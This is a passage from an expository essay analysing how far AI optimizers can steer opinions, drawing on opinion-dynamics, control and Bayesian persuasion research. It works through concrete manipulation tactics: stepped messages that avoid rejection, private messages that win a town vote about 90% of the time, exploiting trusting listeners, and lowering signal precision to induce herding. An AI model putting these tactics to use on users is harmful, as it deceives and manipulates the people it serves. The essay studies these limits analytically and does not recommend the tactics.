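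Finding a good campaign is much harder in such a population. Hegselmann and colleagues study a campaigner who publishes one opinion per period for ten periods and wants as many people as possible to end up inside a target interval. They found the problem extremely difficult even with very few people. The exact methods they tried solved only some cases, and their experiments with genetic algorithms suggest that random search almost never finds a good campaign. One reason is that a resident who moves toward the target may leave her neighbours' confidence radius and stop pulling them toward it too. A state can therefore be in the reachable set even when the optimizer has no practical way to find the messages that lead there.

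### A broadcast that is too strong

A sharp cut-off is convenient but not very believable. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, replace it with a smooth decline. Each person's next opinion is

$$x_i(t+1) = a\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-a)\,u_i\,e^{-\alpha(u_i-x_i)^2}.$$

The first term is the usual averaging with neighbours, and $a$ is the share of influence that comes from them. The second term is the response to the recommendation $u_i$. If the recommendation matches the person's opinion, the exponential is 1 and she accepts it in full. The further the recommendation is from her opinion, the closer the exponential is to 0. The sensitivity $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, so a high $\alpha$ means a narrow range of acceptable messages. The aim is to bring everyone's opinion to 1.

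Suppose that everyone starts at 0 and the system broadcasts one constant message $u$. People who all agree and all hear the same thing continue to agree, so a single number $\xi$ describes the whole population:

$$\xi(t+1) = a\,\xi(t) + (1-a)\,u\,e^{-\alpha(u-\xi(t))^2}.$$

It comes to rest where $\xi = u\,e^{-\alpha(u-\xi)^2}$. With $\alpha = 4$, these are the resting points for several broadcasts:

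| Constant broadcast | Where a population starting at 0 settles |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 0.02 |

The outcome rises with the strength of the message up to about 0.78, then collapses. People at 0 give a message of 0.7 a weight of $e^{-1.96}$, or about 0.14, and a message of 0.9 a weight of only 0.04. The stronger message would move them further if they accepted it, but its weight falls faster than its distance from them grows. With $a = 0.5$, a broadcast of 0.7 brings the population to 0.34 in ten weeks and 0.69 in twenty. People accept more of the message as they approach it, so the climb speeds up in the middle, but a broadcast of 0.9 never brings them close enough for this to begin.

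The collapse is a *fold bifurcation*, in which a small change in a parameter creates two new resting points at once. For weak broadcasts the equation has only one solution, $\xi = u$. At the threshold $u^*$, the curve of responses just touches the line $\xi = \xi$ at a second place, where the two have equal slopes. Those two requirements give

$$\xi = \frac{u^*}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{u^*}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{2\alpha}}, \qquad \xi = u^* e^{-\alpha(u^*-\xi)^2}.$$

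For $\alpha = 4$ the solution is $u^* = 0.7835$, with the second resting point at about 0.22. Above the threshold this point splits into a lower one that attracts nearby opinions and an upper one that repels them. With a broadcast of 0.9, they lie at about 0.05 and 0.55. A population that starts above 0.55 ends at 0.9, and one that starts below 0.55 ends at 0.05, so a population that starts at 0.4 moves away from the message.

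Rescaling the equation shows that the threshold is about $1.57/\sqrt{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 10$, broadcasts above about 0.5 fail. If $\alpha$ is below about 2.5, the threshold is above 1, so no permitted message is too strong. A broadcast just below the threshold succeeds very slowly. At 0.78, a population that starts at 0 needs roughly a hundred weeks.

### How much depends on what rejection does

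The result assumes that rejecting a message moves a listener toward neutrality. If she gives the message a weight of 0.04, the model assigns the other 0.96 of that term to the opinion 0. For example, if everyone in a town holds the opinion −1 and rejects a broadcast of 0.9 almost completely, the town's opinion in the model still moves to −0.5 in one week (with $a = 0.5$).

In a bounded-confidence model, a listener who rejects a message keeps her current opinion. If the smooth model worked that way, the leftover weight would go to her current opinion and the trap would disappear. A broadcast of 0.9 would move people from 0 slowly at first, but nothing would draw them back, and they would pass 0.8 in fifteen weeks. Discounting only delays such a campaign unless it removes the message's effect entirely or is combined with a pull back.

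The pull is realistic in some situations. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people return toward their anchors, and anchors at 0 would provide the same force. The finding that a stronger push can achieve less is therefore most relevant to people who have settled views and are reluctant to listen to anything distant from them. It offers little reassurance about people who have neither an anchor nor a clear starting view.

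### Messages that move in steps

A system that adjusts its messages can avoid the trap. The recommendation that raises a person's opinion most in one week is

$$u^{\text{opt}}(x) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{x}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{x^2}{4} + \frac{1}{2\alpha}}\right\}.$$

Setting the derivative of the response with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u - x = 1/(2\alpha u)$, so the best message is always somewhat ahead of the listener, by a distance that shrinks as she advances. With $\alpha = 4$ and $a = 0.5$, a population at 0 first hears 0.35, which takes it to 0.11, and then hears 0.41. After ten weeks the population is at 0.64 and hears 0.80, and after twenty it is at 0.97. Once the population passes 0.875, the system can recommend 1.

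Grünter and colleagues prove that this policy brings everyone to 1 from any starting opinions. It is also the best policy for every deadline, although it looks only one week ahead. Nobody in the model reacts against a neighbour, so raising one person's opinion never lowers another's, and the higher a person's opinion is now, the higher it will be after her best message. A gain this week therefore never causes a loss later, as it may in the campaign problem. The policy requires each person's current opinion and $\alpha$, but not the network of who listens to whom.

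If the system has only a range for $\alpha$, it should assume the highest value, which means the pickiest listeners. It then still reaches the goal, but more slowly than necessary. If it assumes too low a value, it can fail because its messages are too far from the listeners' current opinions. In one simulation, $\alpha$ was 7 and the system had only the range 3 to 10. It reached the goal when designed for 10 but not when designed for 3.

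When everyone starts at 0, the targeted policy sends everyone the same message, so its effect comes entirely from the steps. Separate messages matter when opinions differ. Grünter and colleagues also simulated 20 people with random starting opinions between −1 and 1. A constant broadcast of 0.9 could leave opinions near the target or far below it, depending on those starting opinions, whereas the targeted policy reached 1.

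The stepping result is more robust than the trap. If rejection left people where they were, the best message would always be 0.35 above the listener's opinion until the message reached the limit of 1. Stepping would move her by about 0.11 a week and still reach the goal. For AI systems, stepping matters more than the failure of broadcasts, because an assistant that converses with each user can observe her opinion and choose the next message accordingly.

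But the proofs make strong assumptions. Everyone has the same sensitivity and divides attention between neighbours and recommendations in the same proportion. The network is connected and symmetric, so a celebrity can't influence her followers more than each of them influences her. The model puts no penalty on making recommendations. For constant broadcasts at $\alpha = 4$, every population is guaranteed to converge to the message only if the message is below about 0.58. Above that, the results for populations that start in agreement still follow from the single equation, but Grünter and colleagues only conjecture that there are no further resting points where people disagree. The model hasn't been fitted to data on people, so 0.7835 is not an estimate of how strong a real message should be.

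### When advice can determine a decision

Stepping requires repeated contact about the same issue. An algorithm that advises a loan manager about an applicant gets one attempt, so its control depends on which decisions a single recommendation could produce. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, write the manager's decision as $g(n, x')$, where $n$ is the recommendation and $x'$ is the applicant information the manager considers. Both the recommendation and the decision lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm has full control of a case if and only if the target decision is in the *range* of $g$, meaning that at least one permitted recommendation leads to it.

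The condition is close to a restatement of the definition, but it shows what to look for. Their loan manager underrates high probabilities of repayment. His decision is

$$g(n) = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{1-n}}.$$

If the algorithm reports the true probability, 0.8, he acts as if it were 0.67. If it reports 0.94 instead, he acts as if it were 0.8. His decision rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the recommendation does, so some recommendation will produce any given decision. He is therefore fully controllable despite the distortion, provided that his habits don't change and the algorithm has an accurate model of them.

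If a judge never goes as high as 0.8 for one group of defendants, no recommendation will produce a decision of 0.8 for a defendant in that group, so control fails when 0.8 is the algorithm's target. But a judge with a narrow range can still be fully controllable. For example, a judge who considers only harsh sentences for murder is fully controllable in murder cases if the algorithm would only ever target harsh sentences there.

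Suppose a person's decision is a weighted average of the AI's advice $n$ and her own view $p$, and call the weight $r$ on the advice her *reliance*. Her decision is $rn + (1-r)p$, so as the advice varies from 0 to 1, the decision varies from $(1-r)p$ to $(1-r)p + r$, a range of width $r$. With a reliance of 0.5 and a view of 0.3, she can end up anywhere between 0.15 and 0.65, and the AI can't bring her to 0.8 unless she relies more on it or changes her own view. The range is much narrower in the smooth model. With $\alpha = 4$ and $a = 0.5$, a single positive message can move a population from 0 to any opinion up to 0.107.

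### When the objective is at fault

An optimizer with complete control of a population can still lack a sensible policy because of what its objective rewards. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) studies a recommender that can steer every user on every topic separately, so lack of control cannot explain any failure.

The platform's objective rewards engagement, defined as the user's opinion multiplied by the recommended stance. Agreement therefore adds more to the objective when it is more extreme. Showing users content that matches their opinion contributes 0.01 for a user at 0.1 and 0.81 for a user at 0.9. The objective counters this with penalties for extreme opinions, for moving users away from where they would settle without the recommender, for strong recommendations, for recommendations far from the user's opinion,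 and for showing neighbours different content.

All these terms grow with the square of the opinions and recommendations, so whether the penalties contain the reward depends on the weights. If each weight is the same for all users and topics, it is enough that

$$w_D + w_P + w_C > \frac{(w_E + 2w_C)^2}{4(w_X + w_C)},$$

where $w_E$ is the weight on engagement, $w_P$ on extreme opinions, $w_D$ on departure from the undisturbed state, $w_X$ on strong recommendations and $w_C$ on mismatch between recommendation and opinion. If $w_P$ and $w_D$ are 0.5 and $w_X$ and $w_C$ are 1, the weight on engagement has to stay below 2. When the condition holds, an optimal policy exists and opinions settle down under it. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* shows how to construct that policy.

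When this condition doesn't hold, there may be no best policy. In one of Mariano and Frasca's examples, a user's opinion starts at 1 and would stay there if the recommendations were always three times as extreme as the opinion. If they are slightly weaker, at $3 - \varepsilon$ times the opinion, the opinion fades towards 0 at the rate $\varepsilon$ and the platform's total score is $1 - \varepsilon/2$. The score is 0.95 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and 0.995 when it is 0.01. But when $\varepsilon$ is 0, the score is 0, because the score comes from the opinion's fall and the opinion never falls. The platform can get as close to a score of 1 as it likes by making $\varepsilon$ smaller, but no policy reaches 1.

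In other cases, an optimal policy exists but destabilizes the population. Mariano and Frasca give an example of ten users, all connected to each other, with opinions on two topics. Under the optimal policy, opinions on the second topic settle. On the first, the users' average opinion grows exponentially, doubling about every 1.4 units of time, while the differences among them settle at fixed sizes because their inner beliefs differ. The users therefore all move toward the same extreme without ever agreeing.

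In a third example, rewards and penalties cancel exactly. One user has opinions on two linked topics, and the optimal recommendations are a fixed multiple, greater than 2, of her current opinions. Her opinions then grow without limit while the score stays at zero. Any policy that stopped the growth would score lower. Mariano and Frasca describe this as an optimum with zero input, but that input is a shifted variable. The recommendations themselves are not zero, and they drive the growth.

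These problems come from the weights in the objective, not from a failure of controllability. Changing the weights would remove them, but more channels, a larger budget or better data about users would not. The reverse is true of the interchangeable residents in the linear models, where a broadcast cannot change the gap between them under any objective. The distinction also affects how to interpret a population's drift to an extreme, which might be the result the optimizer was designed to produce or a by-product of an objective that never specified where opinions should end up.

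The examples prove that harmful weights exist, but not that any platform uses them. They also let opinions grow without limit, whereas real scales are bounded. On a scale from −1 to 1, the equivalent outcome would presumably be a population whose opinions are pushed to one end. Judging the weights also requires knowing how users actually respond, including any discounting of extreme content, which this linear model leaves out.

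### Two or more influencers

An AI that tries to steer a town will rarely be the only influence there. Suppose a resident's opinion returns to 0 every week unless someone pushes it, and two AIs send messages that add directly to it. One AI has a target of 1 and the other a target of −1. Each chooses its message to minimize the squared distance between her opinion and its target, plus the square of its message. Alone, the first AI would send 0.5 and her opinion would end up at 0.5. When both are active, they send 1 and −1, and her opinion stays at 0. The total each AI is trying to minimize is then 2, twice what it would be if neither had sent anything.

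A weaker rival still matters. If the penalty on effort is four times as large for the second AI, the messages become about 0.67 and −0.33, and she ends up at 0.33. The weaker rival reduces the stronger AI's effect by a third, even though the stronger AI pushes harder than it would alone.

Gentil and Bhaya (2026), in *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks*, analyse the general case. Each influencer $m$ has one message stream, a list $g_m$ of the opinions it wants people to hold, and a price of effort $\gamma_m$. Every week it chooses $u_m$ to minimize

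$$\lVert Ax + d + Bu - g_m\rVert^2 + \gamma_m u_m^2,$$

where $Ax + d$ is where the population would go without any messages, anchors included. They prove that each week's game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a set of messages from which no influencer can gain by changing its own. This remains true when the influencers reach the same people and their goals conflict. Conflict changes which messages they send, but not the existence of a single equilibrium.

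Two competing influencers don't always cancel each other out, and can leave a person with an opinion neither of them wants. In the paper's worked example, three people influence one another and have no anchors. The first influencer wants their opinions to be (1, 0, 0), and the second wants (0, 0, 1). Each influencer's messages affect all three people, though in different proportions. Solving the paper's equations gives a resting point of about (0.60, 0.53, 0.49). Both influencers want the second person at 0, but she ends up at about 0.53 because each raises her opinion while trying to raise someone else's. If the two influencers chose their messages jointly to minimize their combined cost, the opinions would settle at about (0.37, 0.31, 0.29).

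At the competitive resting point, the influencers' combined cost for the week is 1.576. If they chose jointly from the same point, it would be 1.349, so competition raises the cost by 16.8%. This price of competition measures the influencers' own losses, not whether the three people are better off with two rivals than with one coordinated campaign.

Coordinating would not let the influencers hold the population at (0.5, 0, 0.5), the state halfway between their goals, either. The competitive outcome is 0.54 away from that state, and no pair of goals could have produced an outcome closer than 0.40, because two message streams can't hold three opinions at arbitrary values. In general, the set of resting points that a group of influencers can produce by varying their goals has only as many dimensions as the group has independent channels of influence. Adding a rival with a new channel therefore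 enlarges the set of possible resting points, even though it may reduce what any one influencer can achieve.

Disagreement about the most influential person does not always have the largest effect. Gentil and Bhaya let the two influencers disagree about one person at a time in the same network. The second person has the most influence over the others, but disagreement about the first shifts the resting point further and leaves the influencers worse off.

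Influencers may never reach the equilibrium if they all react at once. Gentil and Bhaya give the example of three influencers who affect everyone equally. Each chooses its best reply to the others' last messages. If the penalty on effort, $\gamma$, is small, all three correct the same gap, overshoot it and then correct the overshoot. The replies converge when $\gamma$ is above 3 if opinions are held fixed, but $\gamma$ has to be above 7.5 if opinions also change every week. At $\gamma = 6$, the changing population becomes unstable, with swings that eventually grow by about 22% a week, even though each influencer is making its best reply. If the influencers take turns, the process converges for any positive $\gamma$.

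These influencers look only one week ahead and face listeners who respond linearly. When influence fades with distance, rivals also have to choose a position. *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026) models players who choose positions to compete for a resource spread over a space, which could be an audience spread over a range of opinions. Each location divides its resource among the players in proportion to their influence there. The equilibrium in which all players take the same position is always stable for two players, but for more than two it is stable only if their influence reaches far enough. In one dimension, the threshold for $N$ players is proportional to $\sqrt{(N-2)/(N-1)}$. Below that reach, the players split into groups, which compete locally in smaller versions of the same game. The audience in this model doesn't move, but if real audiences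 shift toward the influencers near them, as bounded-confidence models assume, a town with several short-range influencers could end up in several camps even if no influencer intends it.

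## Limits set by what listeners and the optimizer know

The listeners in the models so far react to a message's content and its distance from their own opinion, without considering who sent it or why. But a resident who knows that an assistant's objective rewards yes votes can allow for that, and if she does so correctly, there is a limit to how often any message can win her over.

### Beliefs must average to the prior

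Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, derived this limit for a fully rational listener. Their example is a prosecutor and a judge, but the same reasoning applies to the bridge. Suppose residents vote yes only if they think the bridge is at least 50% likely to stay within budget, and they all start out thinking it is 30% likely (their *prior*). The AI commissions a study and chooses its design, including how often a bridge that would go over budget gets a favourable result. Residents know the design, and the AI has to report the result truthfully.

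Without a study, everyone votes no. A study that is always right would win a resident's vote 30% of the time. The AI can do better with a study that is always favourable when the bridge would stay within budget and is favourable with probability 3/7 when it wouldn't. The probability of a favourable result is then $0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac37 = 0.6$. Bridges that would stay within budget account for half of that, so a resident who sees a favourable result puts the probability of staying within budget at exactly 0.5 and votes yes. She does this 60% of the time, although she knows that the bridge has a 70% chance of going over budget and that the AI designed the study to get her vote.

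No other design does better. A rational resident can't expect a study to make her more confident on average, because if she did, she should be more confident already. Her belief after the study must therefore average 0.3. If she votes yes in a fraction $a$ of cases, her belief is at least 0.5 in those cases and at least 0 in the others, so $0.3 \ge 0.5a$. For any prior $\mu_0$ and any threshold $\tau$ at which people act, the same reasoning gives

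$$a \le \frac{\mu_0}{\tau},$$

or 1 if the ratio is larger than that. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some study can produce any set of beliefs that averages to the prior, so the AI can actually reach the cap. If the prior is 0.01, the cap is 2%. If it is zero, no evidence will ever persuade anyone. The threshold matters as much as the prior. A subsidy that made residents willing to vote yes at 0.3 would raise the cap to 100% without changing anyone's beliefs.

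No study can be expected to move the average belief here, although the average was the easiest thing to steer in the linear models. The AI gains only because a vote flips at a threshold, so it can accept lower confidence in cases it would lose anyway in exchange for higher confidence in cases it can win. Residents who vote yes have a belief of exactly 0.5, so the slightest unfavourable news afterwards would switch them back to no.

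The cap applies to each resident separately, so an AI that sends private messages can make the measure more likely to pass. If everyone sees the same study, the measure passes 60% of the time. With private messages, the AI sends all 1,000 residents a favourable message if the bridge would stay within budget. If the bridge would go over budget, the AI sends a favourable message to 501 randomly chosen residents with probability 0.855, and otherwise to nobody. Each resident still has a 3/7 chance of getting a favourable message when the bridge would go over budget, so those who get one still put the chance that it stays within budget at 0.5. The measure now passes about 90% of the time. This works only if residents don't compare messages, and if they vote on what their own message tells them without working out when their vote would be decisive.

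### When the source can say anything

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader can't gain more under any other communication arrangement, so their cap holds for sources that are free to lie. Such sources may achieve far less than the cap, however. If some message got residents to vote yes, an AI rewarded for yes votes would send it every time. The message would then carry no information, so residents' belief would stay at 0.3 and they would vote no, making the AI's maximum zero instead of 60%.

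*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a source whose interests conflict only partly with the listener's and who can send any message without penalty. In equilibrium, the source reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and communication is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

Suppose the right size for the bridge is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The town wants the right size, and an adviser wants it larger by $b$. Consider an equilibrium with two messages, "small" for anything below a boundary $s$ and "large" for anything above it. The town responds with the middle of the range, $s/2$ or $(1+s)/2$. At the boundary, the adviser must be indifferent between the two, so his ideal, $s+b$, must lie halfway between them:

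$$s + b = \frac{s}{4} + \frac{1+s}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac12 - 2b.$$

With $b = 0.1$ the boundary is at 0.3, and the town learns a little. At $b = 0.25$ the boundary reaches zero, and at that bias and above the only equilibrium is "babbling", in which the adviser's words carry no information. *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, a tutorial on the model, explains that in general the number of ranges falls as the bias grows, until only one is left.

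An AI assistant could fall under either model. It resembles the persuader who has to publish the study's design if it answers millions of people by a stable rule that outsiders can test, but it is closer to the adviser if nobody can check its claims.

### Listeners who already know something

If a newspaper that residents rightly trust has already told them whether the bridge will stay within budget, the cap falls from 60% to 30%, because a study would add nothing. Earlier information can lower the cap but never raise it.

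Questions with a range of answers, such as what the bridge will cost, are less straightforward. In *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, Sorokin (2026) studies how a persuader can spread out people's expectations. Expectations can't become less spread out than they are now, because people keep what they know, or more spread out than they would be if everyone learned the truth. A persuader can't necessarily produce everything between these two limits.

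Sorokin proves that this is correct only if people's existing knowledge sorts the possibilities into ranges that don't overlap. His counterexample can be adapted to the bridge. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 million dollars, and residents have seen a rough estimate. The estimate was "low" if the true cost is below 40 million, "high" if it is above 60 million, and equally likely to be either in between. Residents who saw "low" expect a cost of 26 million, and those who saw "high" expect 74 million. A persuader wants them to expect 25 million half of the time and 75 million the other half. These expectations are slightly more spread out than the current ones and much less spread out than they would be if residents knew the true cost, so they satisfy both limits.

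The persuader still cannot reach the target. A resident who saw "low" knows that the cost is at most 60 million, so no further evidence can make her expect 75 million. To fit the target, she would always have to end up expecting 25 million, but her expectation must average 26 million. As Sorokin puts it, a persuader can add to what people know "but cannot make them forget". Knowing which estimate each resident saw and writing to each one separately would not help, nor would adjusting the target slightly.

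The problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no question, because a single probability describes everything a person believes about the answer. For other questions, the form of people's knowledge matters as well as the amount. For example, an official range for a cost leaves a later persuader every option within its limits, while a noisy estimate of the cost rules some of them out.

### What the listener gets out of it

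A rational listener can't lose on average from a persuader's messages, since she could ignore them. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, bound how much she can gain. In their model, the listener answers $n$ yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct answer. An AI that knows all the answers scores a point each time she answers yes. They prove that if the AI uses a messaging scheme that maximizes its own expected score, her expected score is at most halfway between what she would get from her prior alone and a perfect score. Since her prior alone gets her at least half the points on average, the AI's messages can raise her expected score by at most 50%.

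In the proof, she and the AI can together earn at most 1 point on a question if the true answer is no, and at most 2 if it is yes. So the more yeses the AI gets, the lower her maximum possible score. The AI can always get a fair number of yeses by drawing a second set of answers at random from the prior and showing her both sets without revealing which is real. Wherever at least one set has a yes, yes is at least 50% likely to be right, so answering yes doesn't lower her expected score.

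The listener often gains nothing. If she faces ten independent questions, each with a 0.3 chance that the answer is yes, she gets 7 right on average by always answering no. The general bound would allow her 8.5, but because the questions are independent, the AI can treat each one like the bridge study, and she still gets 7. An AI that told her the truth would get her to 10. She can gain when the answers are correlated, presumably because evidence about one question then reveals something about the others. Yachbes and Tardos found a case with six questions in which her score rises by 26%.

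### A planner who controls only precision

Listeners also learn from each other. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who decide one after another whether to take some action, such as buying a car of uncertain quality. Each person sees what earlier people did and gets a private signal that is correct with probability $q$. A planner chooses $q$ for each person and is penalized for any departure from a baseline. The planner can't lie or select which signals to pass on, knows no more than the public does, and must let everyone see the chosen $q$.

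Let $b$ be the public's probability that the car is good. A person follows her own signal only if its precision is at least as large as both $b$ and $1-b$. Otherwise the signal is too weak to change her mind, and she does what public belief favours. The next person then learns nothing from her choice, so public belief stays the same and a herd has formed.

A planner who wants sales regardless of quality can exploit this. Suppose $b$ is 0.6 and the baseline precision is 0.7. A bad signal would lower a buyer's belief to 0.39, and she wouldn't buy. But if the planner lowers the precision to just under 0.6, she buys whatever the signal, and so does everyone after her. With perfect information these people would buy with probability 0.6, so the planner sells more by keeping them badly informed.

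When belief is somewhat unfavourable, say 0.4, people will act on the planner's signals only if the precision is at least 0.6. But higher precision makes a favourable signal less likely. The chance of one is 48% at a precision of 0.6, 46% at 0.7 and 40% at 1. However, a favourable signal moves belief less when its precision is low. If belief is so low that the baseline signal would no longer sway anyone, the planner may pay for more precision in a last attempt to prevent a permanent herd against the product. If belief is lower still, the extra precision isn't worth the cost. By contrast, a planner who cares about the buyers pays for perfect signals when belief is near 0.5, if they are affordable.

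Persuasion is still capped when people herd. Everyone in the model is rational and buys only at a belief of 0.5 or more, so if the public starts with a belief of 0.4, each person buys with probability at most 0.8. Herding does make early choices last, because people who copy each other stop producing information that could correct a mistake.

### If people take messages at face value

All these limits assume that listeners know how the source chooses its messages and correct for it. People in experiments often fail to screen out false claims, which gives reason to doubt this assumption.

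Suppose that residents treat each message as an honest test with 80% accuracy, but the AI sends "within budget" every time. One message raises their belief from 0.3 to 0.63, and they all vote yes. The 60% cap no longer holds, and neither does the result that a source free to lie conveys nothing. A low prior also gives little protection. At a prior of 0.01, the cap for rational residents is 2%, but four such messages raise trusting residents' belief to 0.72.

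The person with ten questions would answer yes to all of them and get 3 right, but she would have got 7 right by ignoring the AI. Her possible gain from listening to the AI was already limited, and now listening can also leave her worse off.

The limit set by a zero prior still holds, because updating multiplies the odds and zero times anything is zero. But few people are completely certain about a bridge budget. Sorokin's restriction also partly holds. A trusting resident who is sure the cost is at most 60 million still can't come to expect 75 million, unless the messages make her doubt the estimate she saw earlier.

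An AI can steer a mixed town even when everyone hears the same broadcast. Suppose half of the residents are trusting and half are rational, and the AI publishes the verdict "excellent" when the biased study is favourable and "promising" when it isn't. Trusting residents vote yes on either word. Rational residents learn that "promising" is bad news, so they vote yes only on "excellent", which the AI publishes 60% of the time. On average, 80% of the town votes yes.

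### What the optimizer can see

The persuader in these examples knew the residents' prior. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's. In the bridge study, if residents actually start at 0.25 instead of 0.3, a favourable result raises their belief only to 0.44, and nobody votes yes. A study designed for 0.25 would have won the vote half the time, or 53% of the time if the prior was actually 0.3. Because a favourable result from the ideal study brings people exactly to the threshold, slightly overestimating their prior means losing every time, while slightly underestimating it only makes winning a little less likely.

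In control theory, a system is *observable* if its state can be worked out from the available measurements. For the linear models there is a test that mirrors Kalman's. If the optimizer measures $y(t) = M x(t)$ each week and knows its own messages, it can recover the whole state if and only if the rows of

$$M,\; MA,\; MA^2,\; \dots,\; MA^{n-1}$$

together have rank $n$. Take the three people from earlier, with persons 2 and 3 interchangeable, and suppose that the optimizer sees only a poll of the average. Then $M = (\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ and $MA = (0.6, 0.17, 0.17)$. The last two entries are equal in every row, so no series of polls will ever reveal the gap between persons 2 and 3. No message to person 1 could change that gap either. An optimizer whose target is the average loses nothing by this, because the poll measures exactly what it needs.

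Observability is a yes-or-no property, like controllability. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much a given amount of information is worth. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. Two equally likely possibilities make one bit, four make two bits and eight make three. Let $H$ be the uncertainty about the state before the intervention and $H'$ the uncertainty afterwards. Their bound is

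$$H - H' \le D_{\text{blind}} + I,$$

where $D_{\text{blind}}$ is the most uncertainty that an intervention chosen without looking can remove, and $I$ is the information that the optimizer's observation gives about the state. Each bit observed is worth at most one bit of extra control.

Suppose an audience is equally likely to be one of four types, with support for the bridge at 10, 20, 30 or 40. The optimizer's target is exactly 50, and any message adds the same amount whatever the type. Without information about the type, every message leaves four equally likely results, so the uncertainty is still two bits and the chance of hitting 50 is at best one in four. Now suppose the optimizer learns one bit, whether support is below 25. If it is, the optimizer adds 40 points, and if not, it adds 20. Either way, support ends up at 50 or 60 with equal probability. The one bit observed has removed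 one bit of uncertainty from the result and doubled the chance of hitting the target. A second bit that distinguished between the two remaining types would let the optimizer hit 50 every time.

The bound holds because $H - I$ bits of uncertainty remain on average after the observation, and the optimizer has to treat that uncertainty as a blind optimizer would.

In their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd define the blind term as the best that a blind intervention could do from *any* starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose that one argument persuades only types 1 and 2, while another persuades only types 3 and 4, and each leaves the other types unchanged. Without observing the audience, the optimizer persuades half of the time, which reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.5. If it learns which pair the audience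 belongs to, it persuades every time and no uncertainty remains. One bit of information therefore appears to add 1.5 bits of control. But if the audience contained only types 1 and 2, the first argument would remove a full bit without any observation, and the blind term has to include that bit. In practice, a single well-chosen fact about an audience can be worth much more than a comparison with the blind campaign would suggest.

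Imperfect observations give the optimizer less information. If its guess about a fifty-fifty question is right 90% of the time, it has 0.53 bits of information about the answer, not 0.9. And if a population's own dynamics create uncertainty, the optimizer has to keep gathering information. If the range of possible states doubles each week under every available intervention, the optimizer needs one bit a week just to keep its uncertainty from growing.

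The bound is a poor guide to whether an AI can move people on average. In the four-type example, a blind optimizer can add 25 points and bring expected support to 50. The bound also doesn't rule out interventions that push everyone to the same place, such as the constant message in the three-person model without anchors, which works without any information about people's opinions. Entropy doesn't measure the size of a miss, since "50 or 60" and "50 or 90" both count as one bit. Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a wider class of convex costs, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

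The bound offers only weak protection against a conversational AI. Identifying the types of 1,000 independent residents takes 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. Most of what people type has no bearing on the bridge, but an assistant that talks with them every day needs only a little of it to be relevant. An optimizer that sees only weekly poll averages is much more constrained.

### Learning while steering

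An optimizer may see everyone's opinion and still not know how each person will respond to a push. In the model by Paul and colleagues, each person's susceptibility $h_i$ is hidden from the planner. A push of strength $u$ closes a fraction $h_i u$ of the gap between the person's opinion and the target, and people then mix their opinions with their neighbours'. The planner predicts the result, compares it with what happens and corrects its estimate of $h_i$.

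People near the target reveal almost nothing about their susceptibility. With a push of strength 1 and no influence from neighbours, a person 0.5 from the target moves by 0.2 if their susceptibility is 0.4 and by 0.1 if it is 0.2, which is easy to tell apart. At a distance of 0.02, the movements are only 0.008 and 0.004. Learning people's susceptibility therefore requires their opinions to stay away from the target, which conflicts with the planner's goal of moving them there.

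Paul and colleagues' algorithm therefore estimates the susceptibilities only while everyone is further from the target than some margin. It then steers closer, shrinks the margin and starts again. Eventually it stops estimating and accepts whatever error is left. In their simulations, a planner who had to learn the susceptibilities ended up further from the target than one who had the same budget but knew them from the start.

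Neighbours' influence on each other can also hide who responded to the planner's pushes. In a town where everyone adopts the average opinion each week, one round of pushes reveals only the total response. To find out who responded, the planner would have to vary the pushes, for example by pushing residents one at a time.

Until the estimates improve, the planner has to be cautious. The convergence proof requires $h_i u$ to stay below 1, so the planner uses an upper estimate of each resident's susceptibility. If a resident's true susceptibility is 0.2 but the upper estimate is 0.8, a push meant to close half of the gap closes only an eighth. Halving the gap then takes more than five rounds instead of one. This delay protects a town mainly when there is a deadline.

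### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even perfect knowledge of a population can become wrong when the optimizer publishes it. Suppose a pollster knows that 46% of the town will vote yes. If residents like to be on the winning side, the published figure will itself cost the measure some votes. Say that a forecast of $F$ leads to a result of

$$v(F) = 46 + 0.3\,(F - 50).$$

A forecast of 46 then produces 44.8, so the pollster is wrong because people responded to the forecast. Herbert Simon asked in 1954 whether an accurate public forecast is possible at all under such conditions, in a paper on bandwagon and underdog effects in elections. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked the same question that year in a paper on the predictability of social events.

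Both answered yes, provided that the reaction is continuous. The curve $v(F)$ can't be below 0 at a forecast of 0 or above 100 at a forecast of 100, so it must meet the line where the result equals the forecast. Here that happens at 44.3. If the residents preferred underdogs, with −0.3 in place of 0.3, it would happen at 46.9. A discontinuous reaction can make every public forecast wrong, as it would if the town voted 55% yes after any forecast below 50 and 45% yes after any other.

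The theorem shows that an accurate forecast exists, but the forecaster has to learn the reaction curve to find it. Keeping a reputation for accuracy also limits what a forecaster can do. To get the measure past 50% in the first example, the pollster would have to announce at least 63.3% and be 13 points off. Residents who noticed would presumably give the next forecast less weight.

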